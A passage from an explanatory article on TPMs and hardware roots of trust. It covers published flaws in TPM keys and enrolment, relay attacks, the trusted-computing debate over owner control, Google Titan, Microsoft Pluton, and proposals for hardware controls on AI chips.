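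They found no injected keys in Intel's or AMD's firmware TPMs, which generate keys quickly enough not to need injection. But the test can miss cases. The researchers had only seven EKs from STMicroelectronics, and the test detected no injection among them, although the company's certification documents describe generating keys outside the chip. The rules allow injection, and nothing in the study suggests that a maker kept copies of the keys. But for chips with injected keys, the first premise depends on factory procedures that a verifier cannot inspect.

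The study's most serious discovery was in three versions of Intel's firmware TPM, where the last 32 bits of the secret number used for each signature were always the same. Nine signatures therefore leak 288 bits, more than the 256 in a typical elliptic-curve key, and the researchers recovered private keys from that many. Unlike TPM-Fail, this attack required no timing measurements, so it also works on signatures made years ago. A verifier that had received nine quotes signed with such a key could have forged more.

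Later Intel firmware does not have the flaw. Intel had never disclosed it, and Svenda and colleagues could not tell whether the company had fixed it deliberately or removed it by accident while changing other code.

### What the maker certifies

An EK certificate describes where a chip came from, and it remains valid even if someone later extracts the key. An emulator with a stolen EK can present the same certificate as the real chip. Someone who stole the maker's signing key could also certify TPMs that never existed. Verifiers therefore need an up-to-date list of revoked certificates and a list of firmware versions they no longer accept.

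Makers can also have a TPM model evaluated independently, under the international Common Criteria scheme or the American FIPS 140 standard. Svenda and colleagues found 85 such certificates for TPM 2.0 products: 30 each for Infineon and STMicroelectronics, 23 for Nuvoton and two for Microsoft's virtual TPMs. Neither scheme had certified the firmware TPMs of Intel or AMD, or any TPM based on Microsoft's Pluton processor.

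Evaluation did not reliably find bad cryptography. The ROCA and TPM-Fail vulnerabilities both affected chips certified under Common Criteria at EAL4+, the level of every such certificate in the study. One certified Nuvoton version always set the first bit of the secret number used in one type of signature to 1. That reveals too little for a practical attack, but a simple statistical test would have caught it. The public documents the researchers inspected did not explain changes in the chips' cryptography, and vendors' security bulletins often left out affected versions, so owners could not always tell whether they needed to replace their keys.

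### Two keys, one chip

Microsoft's *Key Attestation* explains that without enrolment, a certifying service might accept an AK created outside any TPM. *How To Bind A TPM's Attestation Keys With Its Endorsement Key* (2023), a paper from the University of Surrey, concluded that each method then available failed to solve the problem, could not run on a real TPM, or both. It proposed a new method with a security proof and tested it on a real TPM.

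Intel researchers found two flaws in enrolment that became public in August 2026. AMD's firmware TPMs have both, and Intel's products are also affected. The CERT Coordination Center's *TCG TPM 2.0 reference code found vulnerable to information leakage* (2026) traces the flaws to the Trusted Computing Group's reference code, which other makers also use. On 12 August the centre still listed the status of Infineon, Nuvoton, STMicroelectronics and Microsoft as unknown.

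- **CVE-2026-6726.** The code did not clear some memory before reusing it. According to the Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 Improper Object Slot Reuse* (2026), an attacker could obtain a certificate for an AK that was not in the TPM and then use it to sign false quotes. The flaw affected every revision up to version 184, from 2025.
- **CVE-2026-6727.** The time that the TPM took to decrypt data with an RSA key depended on the data. An attacker could use this to recover the enrolment secret and so obtain a certificate for a false AK.

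Both attacks require administrator rights on the machine. That requirement is a weak safeguard, since a verifier requests a quote because someone may have taken control of the machine.

AMD's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Reference Code Errata* covers Ryzen desktop processors from the 3000 to the 9000 series, many laptop and embedded models, Threadripper and the small EPYC 4004 and 4005 servers. AMD sent fixes to computer makers between May and August 2026, and owners receive them as firmware updates. For the first flaw, Intel (2026) lists products from 8th-generation Core processors to the second series of Core Ultra, along with several Xeon and Atom lines. Intel rates the flaw 6.8 out of 10, while AMD and the Trusted Computing Group rate it 8.5 because they count a loss of confidentiality as well as damage to integrity.

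The software TPM libtpms already had a fix for the first flaw, under a vulnerability number from 2021, but the flaw remained in the shared reference code for years afterwards.

A certifying service can protect itself without waiting for every TPM to be updated. In the 2025 enrolment method, the service encrypts a temporary key to the EK, and the TPM uses that key to certify the AK and report its firmware version. The certified statement contains two names for the AK, which differ if the AK is in the TPM and are identical if it came from outside, so the service only has to compare them.

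The Trusted Computing Group's *Extended VRT0010-11 Guidance* (2026) recommends moving to elliptic-curve EKs to counter the timing flaw. A service that still needs RSA can set a deadline. The attack needs about one timed decryption per bit, so if the fastest affected TPM takes 100 milliseconds per decryption, a 100-second deadline allows 1,000 attempts, enough for fewer than half of the 2,048 bits. The guidance also advises repeating the checks, since some TPMs may let an attacker reinstall old firmware. Newer TPMs can have an EK that changes automatically with each firmware version, so an old version can be detected.

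### A genuine chip in another machine

Malware that controls a laptop can forward a verifier's request for a quote to a second computer, which belongs to the attacker and has clean software and a genuine TPM. The malware then returns that computer's answer. The certificate is valid, the number is fresh and the log matches the registers, but the quote describes the wrong computer. This relay works even if every TPM is flawless. Bryan Parno described the problem in 2008 and called it the cuckoo attack.

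The most direct solution is for the verifier to know in advance which chip to expect. A company can record each laptop's EK on delivery and accept only AKs enrolled under those EKs. Parno also considered printing a fingerprint of the TPM's key on the computer's case. For computers whose EKs the verifier has not recorded, the 2025 enrolment guidance refers to the Trusted Computing Group's *Platform Certificate Profile*, which defines a certificate linking a TPM to the machine that contains it.

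This reply conflicts with the privacy methods, which are meant to stop verifiers from recognising a chip. A certifying service can reduce the conflict by checking the EK itself and telling the verifier only that the machine belongs to the company.

Binding the TPM to the processor, either by building it in or through the second root of trust proposed for data centres, makes the TPM harder to move to another machine. But malware can still forward the request to a second computer with its own processor and TPM. The verifier must therefore know which processor to expect, just as it would have to know the EK.

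A verifier that wants to send a secret to a machine can protect the connection instead. The measured software creates a key for the connection, and the quote includes that key's hash. The malware can then relay the encrypted messages but cannot read them. This does not help a person at the infected laptop, who may see a reassuring result and type in a password.

Timing the answer is a less promising way to detect a relay. A signature took roughly 0.07 to 0.2 seconds on three chips for which Svenda and colleagues plotted signing times. Forwarding a message across a local network can take less than a millisecond, so a nearby relay would be hard to notice.

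Somebody must identify a chip before it can be revoked. A TPM that produces attestations for hundreds of machines may stand out if it always uses the same AK, or the same DAA pseudonym with one verifier. The certifying service or the verifier can then reject it. If the attacker enrols a new AK for each machine, only the certifying service can see that the AKs share one EK. If the TPM uses random DAA pseudonyms, nobody can link its attestations.

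## Whom the root of trust serves: owners, Google Titan, Microsoft Pluton and AI chips

Whether a root of trust protects a computer's owner or restricts them depends on who makes the chip, who controls its firmware, who possesses the machine and who relies on its reports. A company that checks its own laptops before they join its network is both the owner and the one relying on the reports, so the check works in its favour. A film studio that asks a customer's PC for the same report may want to restrict what the customer can do.

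| Machine | Makes the chip | Controls its firmware | Possesses the machine | Relies on its reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home PC with a discrete TPM | A chip maker such as Infineon | The chip maker | The owner | The owner, an employer or a game publisher |
| Google server with a Titan chip | Google, through a contract factory | Google | Google | Google |
| PC with Microsoft's Pluton as its TPM | AMD or Qualcomm, to Microsoft's design | Microsoft | The owner | The owner, an employer or Microsoft's services |
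| AI chip under governance proposals | Nvidia or a competitor | The maker, or several parties jointly | A data-centre operator, perhaps abroad | A government |

### The objection to attestation

The public dispute began in 2002, when Microsoft was planning Palladium, its secure mode for Windows. In *Trusted Computing*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, Schoen (2003) welcomed most of the design, including sealed storage. His main objection was to remote attestation.

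In 2003 a website had no reliable way to tell which software a visitor was using. Some banks required Internet Explorer, so customers set other browsers to identify themselves as Internet Explorer. Users did the same when Microsoft's MSN site briefly refused rival browsers. With attestation, the site would receive signed hashes of the software that was running. Schoen wrote in *Give TCPA an Owner Override* that the site would get either the truth or "a highly suspicious 'No Comment'".

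The same check could shut out competing products. The programmers of Samba, a free file server, had studied Microsoft's network protocol until their program could replace a Windows server. Even if Samba imitated the protocol perfectly, it would fail attestation because its code has a different hash from Microsoft's.

Attestation also allows remote enforcement of digital rights management (DRM), the technical restrictions on copying films and music. Before sending a film, a studio can confirm that the customer's player applies the restrictions. Without that check, the customer could substitute a player that ignores them.

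The Cambridge security researcher Ross Anderson made the argument in economic terms in *`Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions* (2003). He cited the theory that a software company is worth about as much as its customers would have to spend to switch to competitors. In 2003 a law firm could leave Microsoft Office by installing another program, training its staff and converting its files. If a thousand clients had sent it protected documents, it would also need each client's permission. Anderson concluded that control of a PC would pass from its owner to whoever wrote its software.

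He correctly predicted that the chip would move into the main processor. He also warned that the consequences of turning it off might be intolerable by 2008, a date that was too early at best. Richard Stallman, the founder of the free software movement, had called the plan "treacherous computing". In a 2015 postscript to *Can You Trust Your Computer?*, he judged that the TPM had failed completely as a basis for DRM and that the existing chips were not dangerous.

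Stallman reversed that judgement in 2022, writing that TPM 2.0 did support remote attestation and could support DRM. His example of actual harm is Google's Play Integrity service, which lets a phone app check that it is running on an official version of Android. Some banking apps therefore do not work on GrapheneOS, a modified version. Schoen had predicted this kind of exclusion, although this case does not involve a PC's TPM.

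### Owner override

Schoen proposed a remedy called Owner Override, which Boing Boing's *Making trusted computing safe for Democracy* (2002) described at an early stage. It would let owners physically at the computer order the TPM to sign PCR values they chose instead of the real ones. Malware could not do this remotely. An employer would hold the owner's credentials for its laptops, so its staff could not use the override against it.

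With the override, a valid signature on a quote would no longer prove that the registers held the reported values, because the owner could have substituted false ones and the verifier could not tell. Attestation would still work as well as before for owners checking their own machines, but it would be useless to a verifier that distrusts the owner.

Schoen acknowledged that volunteers who lend their computers to a scientific project could return false results undetected, and that attestation could not prevent cheating in online games. He considered this acceptable because ordinary PCs had never offered such guarantees. *Fixing Trusted Computing*, a blog post from Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), endorsed the idea, but Schoen reported that the companies in the Trusted Computing Group (TCG) had resisted it. TPM 2.0 has no such function.

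Another option was to leave the chip unchanged and regulate what companies did with its reports. Stanford CIS (2003), from the university's Center for Internet and Society, compares the two approaches without deciding between them. Under regulation, a company can easily present an anti-competitive restriction as a security measure. The override avoids the need to judge motives, but it also removes the legitimate uses.

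Owners determined to deceive a verifier can already relay its requests to a second computer, which is a rough substitute for what Schoen proposed. But the relay takes money and skill, and Schoen wanted every owner to have the choice.

### The reply that the chip is passive and optional

David Safford, an IBM researcher giving his own views, wrote the most detailed reply. In *Clarifying Misinformation on TCPA*, Safford (2002) accused the critics of confusing the TPM with Palladium and DRM. The chip answers requests and cannot run or block anything. Owners can disable it, and on IBM's machines they could unplug it. He thought DRM was "stupid", but compared blaming the TPM for it to banning encryption because terrorists can use it.

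Safford was right about the errors. The FAQ he criticised described a chip that controlled start-up, while Anderson's August 2003 revision describes one that passively stores hashes. But a passive chip is enough to cause the harm that worried Schoen, because it is the remote server that refuses access.

The same applies to the argument that attestation is voluntary. Owners can decline to send a report, but they then lose any service that requires it. In *EFF Comments on LT Policy on Owner/User Choice and Control 0.8*, Schoen (2003) told Intel that its planned security hardware could reduce owners' control "even when deployed on an opt-in basis".

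Safford's stronger argument was that the early TPM was a poor tool for DRM, which treats the owner as the expected attacker. The chip's designers wanted to protect users' data from malicious software and did not try to make the chip resist physical attacks by its owner. He added that IBM had never recorded its chips' endorsement keys because no customer had asked it to, so nobody could certify the chips' reports to a third party. This protected owners only as long as IBM did not start recording the keys.

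The TCG acknowledged the problem in its draft principles, which EFF (2004) noted mentioned both a shift of power within the PC and new threats to competition. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Design, Implementation, and Usage Principles (Best Practices)* (2011) includes "owner control" among its aims. Such principles can guide chip designers, but the operator of a website that requires a report need not follow them.

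Boing Boing's *The coming civil war over general purpose computing* (2012) distinguishes "lockdown" from "certainty". Under lockdown, the manufacturer chooses which signing keys a computer accepts, and the owner cannot start software that isn't signed with them. Under certainty, the owner chooses the keys and learns whether the software matches them. The article attributes the signature check to the TPM, although on PCs Secure Boot performs it. The distinction still holds because the same hardware can serve either purpose.

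### Games that require a TPM

Online games now use the root of trust on a large scale. Battlefield 6 requires Secure Boot and TPM 2.0, according to a headline in WinFuture's German news report *Neue Windows-Hardware* (2026). Riot Games has required both for Valorant on Windows 11 since 2021. Activision announced in 2025 that Microsoft's attestation servers would check the start-up records of PCs running Call of Duty: Black Ops 7, so the game would not have to rely on the PC's own report.

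Here the player possesses the machine, while the publisher relies on the report and treats the player as a possible attacker. Cheating software often tries to load before Windows to hide from the game's anti-cheat program. Secure Boot can block such software, and measured boot can reveal it. A permanent chip identity can also make it harder for a banned player to return with a new account.

Schoen's override would defeat these checks, as he said it would. This would also hurt honest players, who benefit from reports that their opponents cannot falsify. The harm to them is a real argument against the override, and it does not depend on a publisher's market power.

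The requirement also bears out the objection. Players can turn the TPM off, but then they cannot play a game they may have paid for, though this is a small harm compared with losing access to a bank. Someone who changes the start-up software for an innocent reason may be refused just as a cheat would be. Battlefield 6 does not support Linux either, but the TPM is not the only obstacle, because the game's anti-cheat program needs Windows.

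The checks do not cover everything a person with physical control of the PC can do. Some cheats use an expansion card that reads the game's memory without running any software on the PC's processor. In December 2025 Riot disclosed that firmware on certain Asus, Gigabyte, MSI and ASRock motherboards reported that protection against such cards was on before it was fully working. Players needed new firmware. A correctly working TPM could not have detected the problem, as with the Dell laptop's false measurements.

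### Titan, where the owner is the verifier

Google announced Titan, a security chip for its own servers, in 2017. Google's article *Titan in depth* from that year describes a chip placed between the server's boot firmware and the first component that reads it. Unlike a TPM, Titan can prevent the server from starting:

1. At power-on, Titan holds the rest of the machine in reset. It tests its own memory and runs code from read-only memory.
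2. That code checks the signature on Titan's own firmware.
3. Titan's firmware checks the signature on the server's boot firmware. The server cannot read the boot firmware in the meantime.
4. If the check succeeds, Titan releases the machine from reset and the server starts.

Titan also gives each server an identity. During manufacture, Google generates unique key material for each chip and records it in a database. A chip can later request a certificate from Google's internal certificate authority, which checks the request against the database. Several administrators must approve the process together. Titan's keys also depend on the identity of its firmware, so after fixing a bug Google can limit new certificates to chips with the repaired version.

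Google chooses the rules, enforces them on its own machines and reads the results, so the dispute over owners' control hardly arises. The likely threats are suppliers, intruders and individual employees. A cloud customer, however, rents the machine and has to trust Google for the chip, its firmware and its identity.

Open designs let outsiders inspect at least part of a root of trust. OpenTitan, which Google and the non-profit company lowRISC launched in 2019, publishes the design of a complete root-of-trust chip, and Nuvoton began producing the chip in 2025. Caliptra is an open design for a block inside a larger data-centre processor. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia introduced it in 2022, and its second version added post-quantum signatures. With either design, a buyer still needs evidence that the factory built what the published files describe. Schoen raised the same concern about TPMs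 in 2003, pointing out that a malicious chip could leak secrets through the attestations it signs.

### Pluton and control of the firmware

Microsoft announced Pluton in November 2020 with AMD, Intel and Qualcomm. Pluton is a security processor that Microsoft designed to sit inside the main processor, based on work for the 2013 Xbox One console. Microsoft gave two reasons for the design. Unlike a discrete TPM, Pluton has no external connection for attackers to tap. PC owners also received security firmware from many companies and often did not install it.

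Pluton can act as a TPM 2.0, so BitLocker and other Windows features work with it unchanged. Microsoft writes and maintains its firmware. According to Microsoft, Pluton loads a copy from flash memory on the motherboard when the computer powers on, and Windows can then replace it with a newer version from Windows Update. Computer makers decide whether to enable Pluton as the TPM, or they let the owner choose.

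Pluton's connection to the Xbox led many people to suspect that it was meant for DRM. Microsoft denied that this was the main purpose, and Bacchus quoted its statement that Pluton was about "mainstream security and protecting identity and encryption keys". Microsoft's control of several roles is a better reason for concern. An employer can use Microsoft's Intune service to refuse documents to PCs whose reports look unhealthy. If Pluton is the TPM, Microsoft wrote the operating system, the firmware that signs the report and the service that evaluates it. This makes updates easier to coordinate, but the chip provides no independent evidence to an owner or employer who doubts Microsoft.

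The older update route through computer makers also remains in use alongside Windows Update. The fixes that AMD sent them for the 2026 flaws in the shared TPM code include a package labelled for both AMD's own TPM and Pluton.

In October 2026 Microsoft ended Pluton's role as a TPM on new hardware. The Windows forum post *Microsoft Pluton 2026 silicon no longer serves as TPM* reproduces the notice. AMD and Qualcomm platforms introduced from 2026 will use either the chip maker's firmware TPM or a discrete TPM chip, as Intel platforms do. Microsoft still supports older devices that use Pluton as their TPM, and new devices still include Pluton as a separate security processor for Windows.

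Microsoft gave no reason. WinFuture mentions compatibility, supply chains, a new security strategy and difficulties at hardware partners as possible reasons, but gives no evidence for any of them. Microsoft will no longer write the TPM firmware on these new machines. The change also reverses the advice in an earlier version of the Microsoft page, which encouraged owners to make Pluton the default TPM.

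### Governing AI chips by the same means

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but it has little control over a chip after the sale. In *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed building controls into the chips. They argued that commercial products already contained much of the necessary technology, such as the TPMs used against cheating in games, but acknowledged that existing features would need strengthening against a capable adversary.

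Such a scheme needs an identity for each chip, a record of the software it started, and signed reports, all of which a TPM supplies. Nvidia's data-centre chips have offered something similar since the H100. That chip can prove to a cloud customer that it is genuine and running approved firmware, but the governance proposals need more than this.

A location check is the simplest addition. A trusted server sends the chip a fresh number and times the signed reply. Since light travels about 300 kilometres per millisecond, a reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip at most 1,500 kilometres away. The holder can make the chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem closer without extracting the key. An ordinary TPM is too slow for this, because a signature that takes 0.1 seconds adds 15,000 kilometres to the limit unless the server can subtract the signing time precisely.

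Measuring a workload is harder because a PCR does not show how a program is used. The same training program produces the same hash whether it runs for an hour on eight chips or for three months on 50,000. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes a second processor that would monitor the AI chip's activity and apply rules to it. A tamper-resistant enclosure would protect both processors, and the parties to an agreement could update the rules together.

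A TPM also cannot enforce a rule against the person who has the machine. It can withhold a key, but the processor can keep running without it. Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes placing thousands of small security blocks among an AI chip's working circuits. Each block would need a fresh, signed licence to keep its part of the chip running, so an attacker would have to defeat many of them.

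Physical access is the weakest point. Researchers have attacked TPMs with modest equipment by resetting the chip or disturbing its voltage, and a state could afford far better equipment. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2025) showed that the problem extends to data centres. The researchers built a device for under $1,000 that read a server's memory traffic, and used it to extract attestation keys from Intel and AMD systems. With those keys, they could also undermine the assurance that an Nvidia chip was running in its protected mode.

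Controls on AI chips resemble DRM, which also tries to restrict how people use hardware in their possession. DRM has a poor record because one person who breaks it can copy the film for everyone. Supporters of chip controls reply that nobody can copy a chip. Someone who opens one enclosure gains one chip, while training a leading model takes many thousands, and inspectors might notice the damage. This is a good answer to attacks that have to be repeated on every chip, but not to a firmware bug or a stolen signing key, either of which could unlock all the chips at once.

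An off-switch also raises a political problem that Anderson anticipated. He told a TCG symposium that a future American president might have one button to launch missiles at China and another to turn off China's PCs, and asked which the Chinese would fear more. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chip. Nvidia replied publicly that its chips had no kill switches and should not have them, because anyone who found such a mechanism could exploit it.

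American legislators have focused on location. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025 and members of both parties introduced in the House, would require location verification on export-controlled chips within 180 days of becoming law. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it was developing optional software for data-centre operators to monitor their chips, including their location. Operators could use the software to demonstrate compliance, but it could not track smuggled chips if the smugglers chose not to install it.
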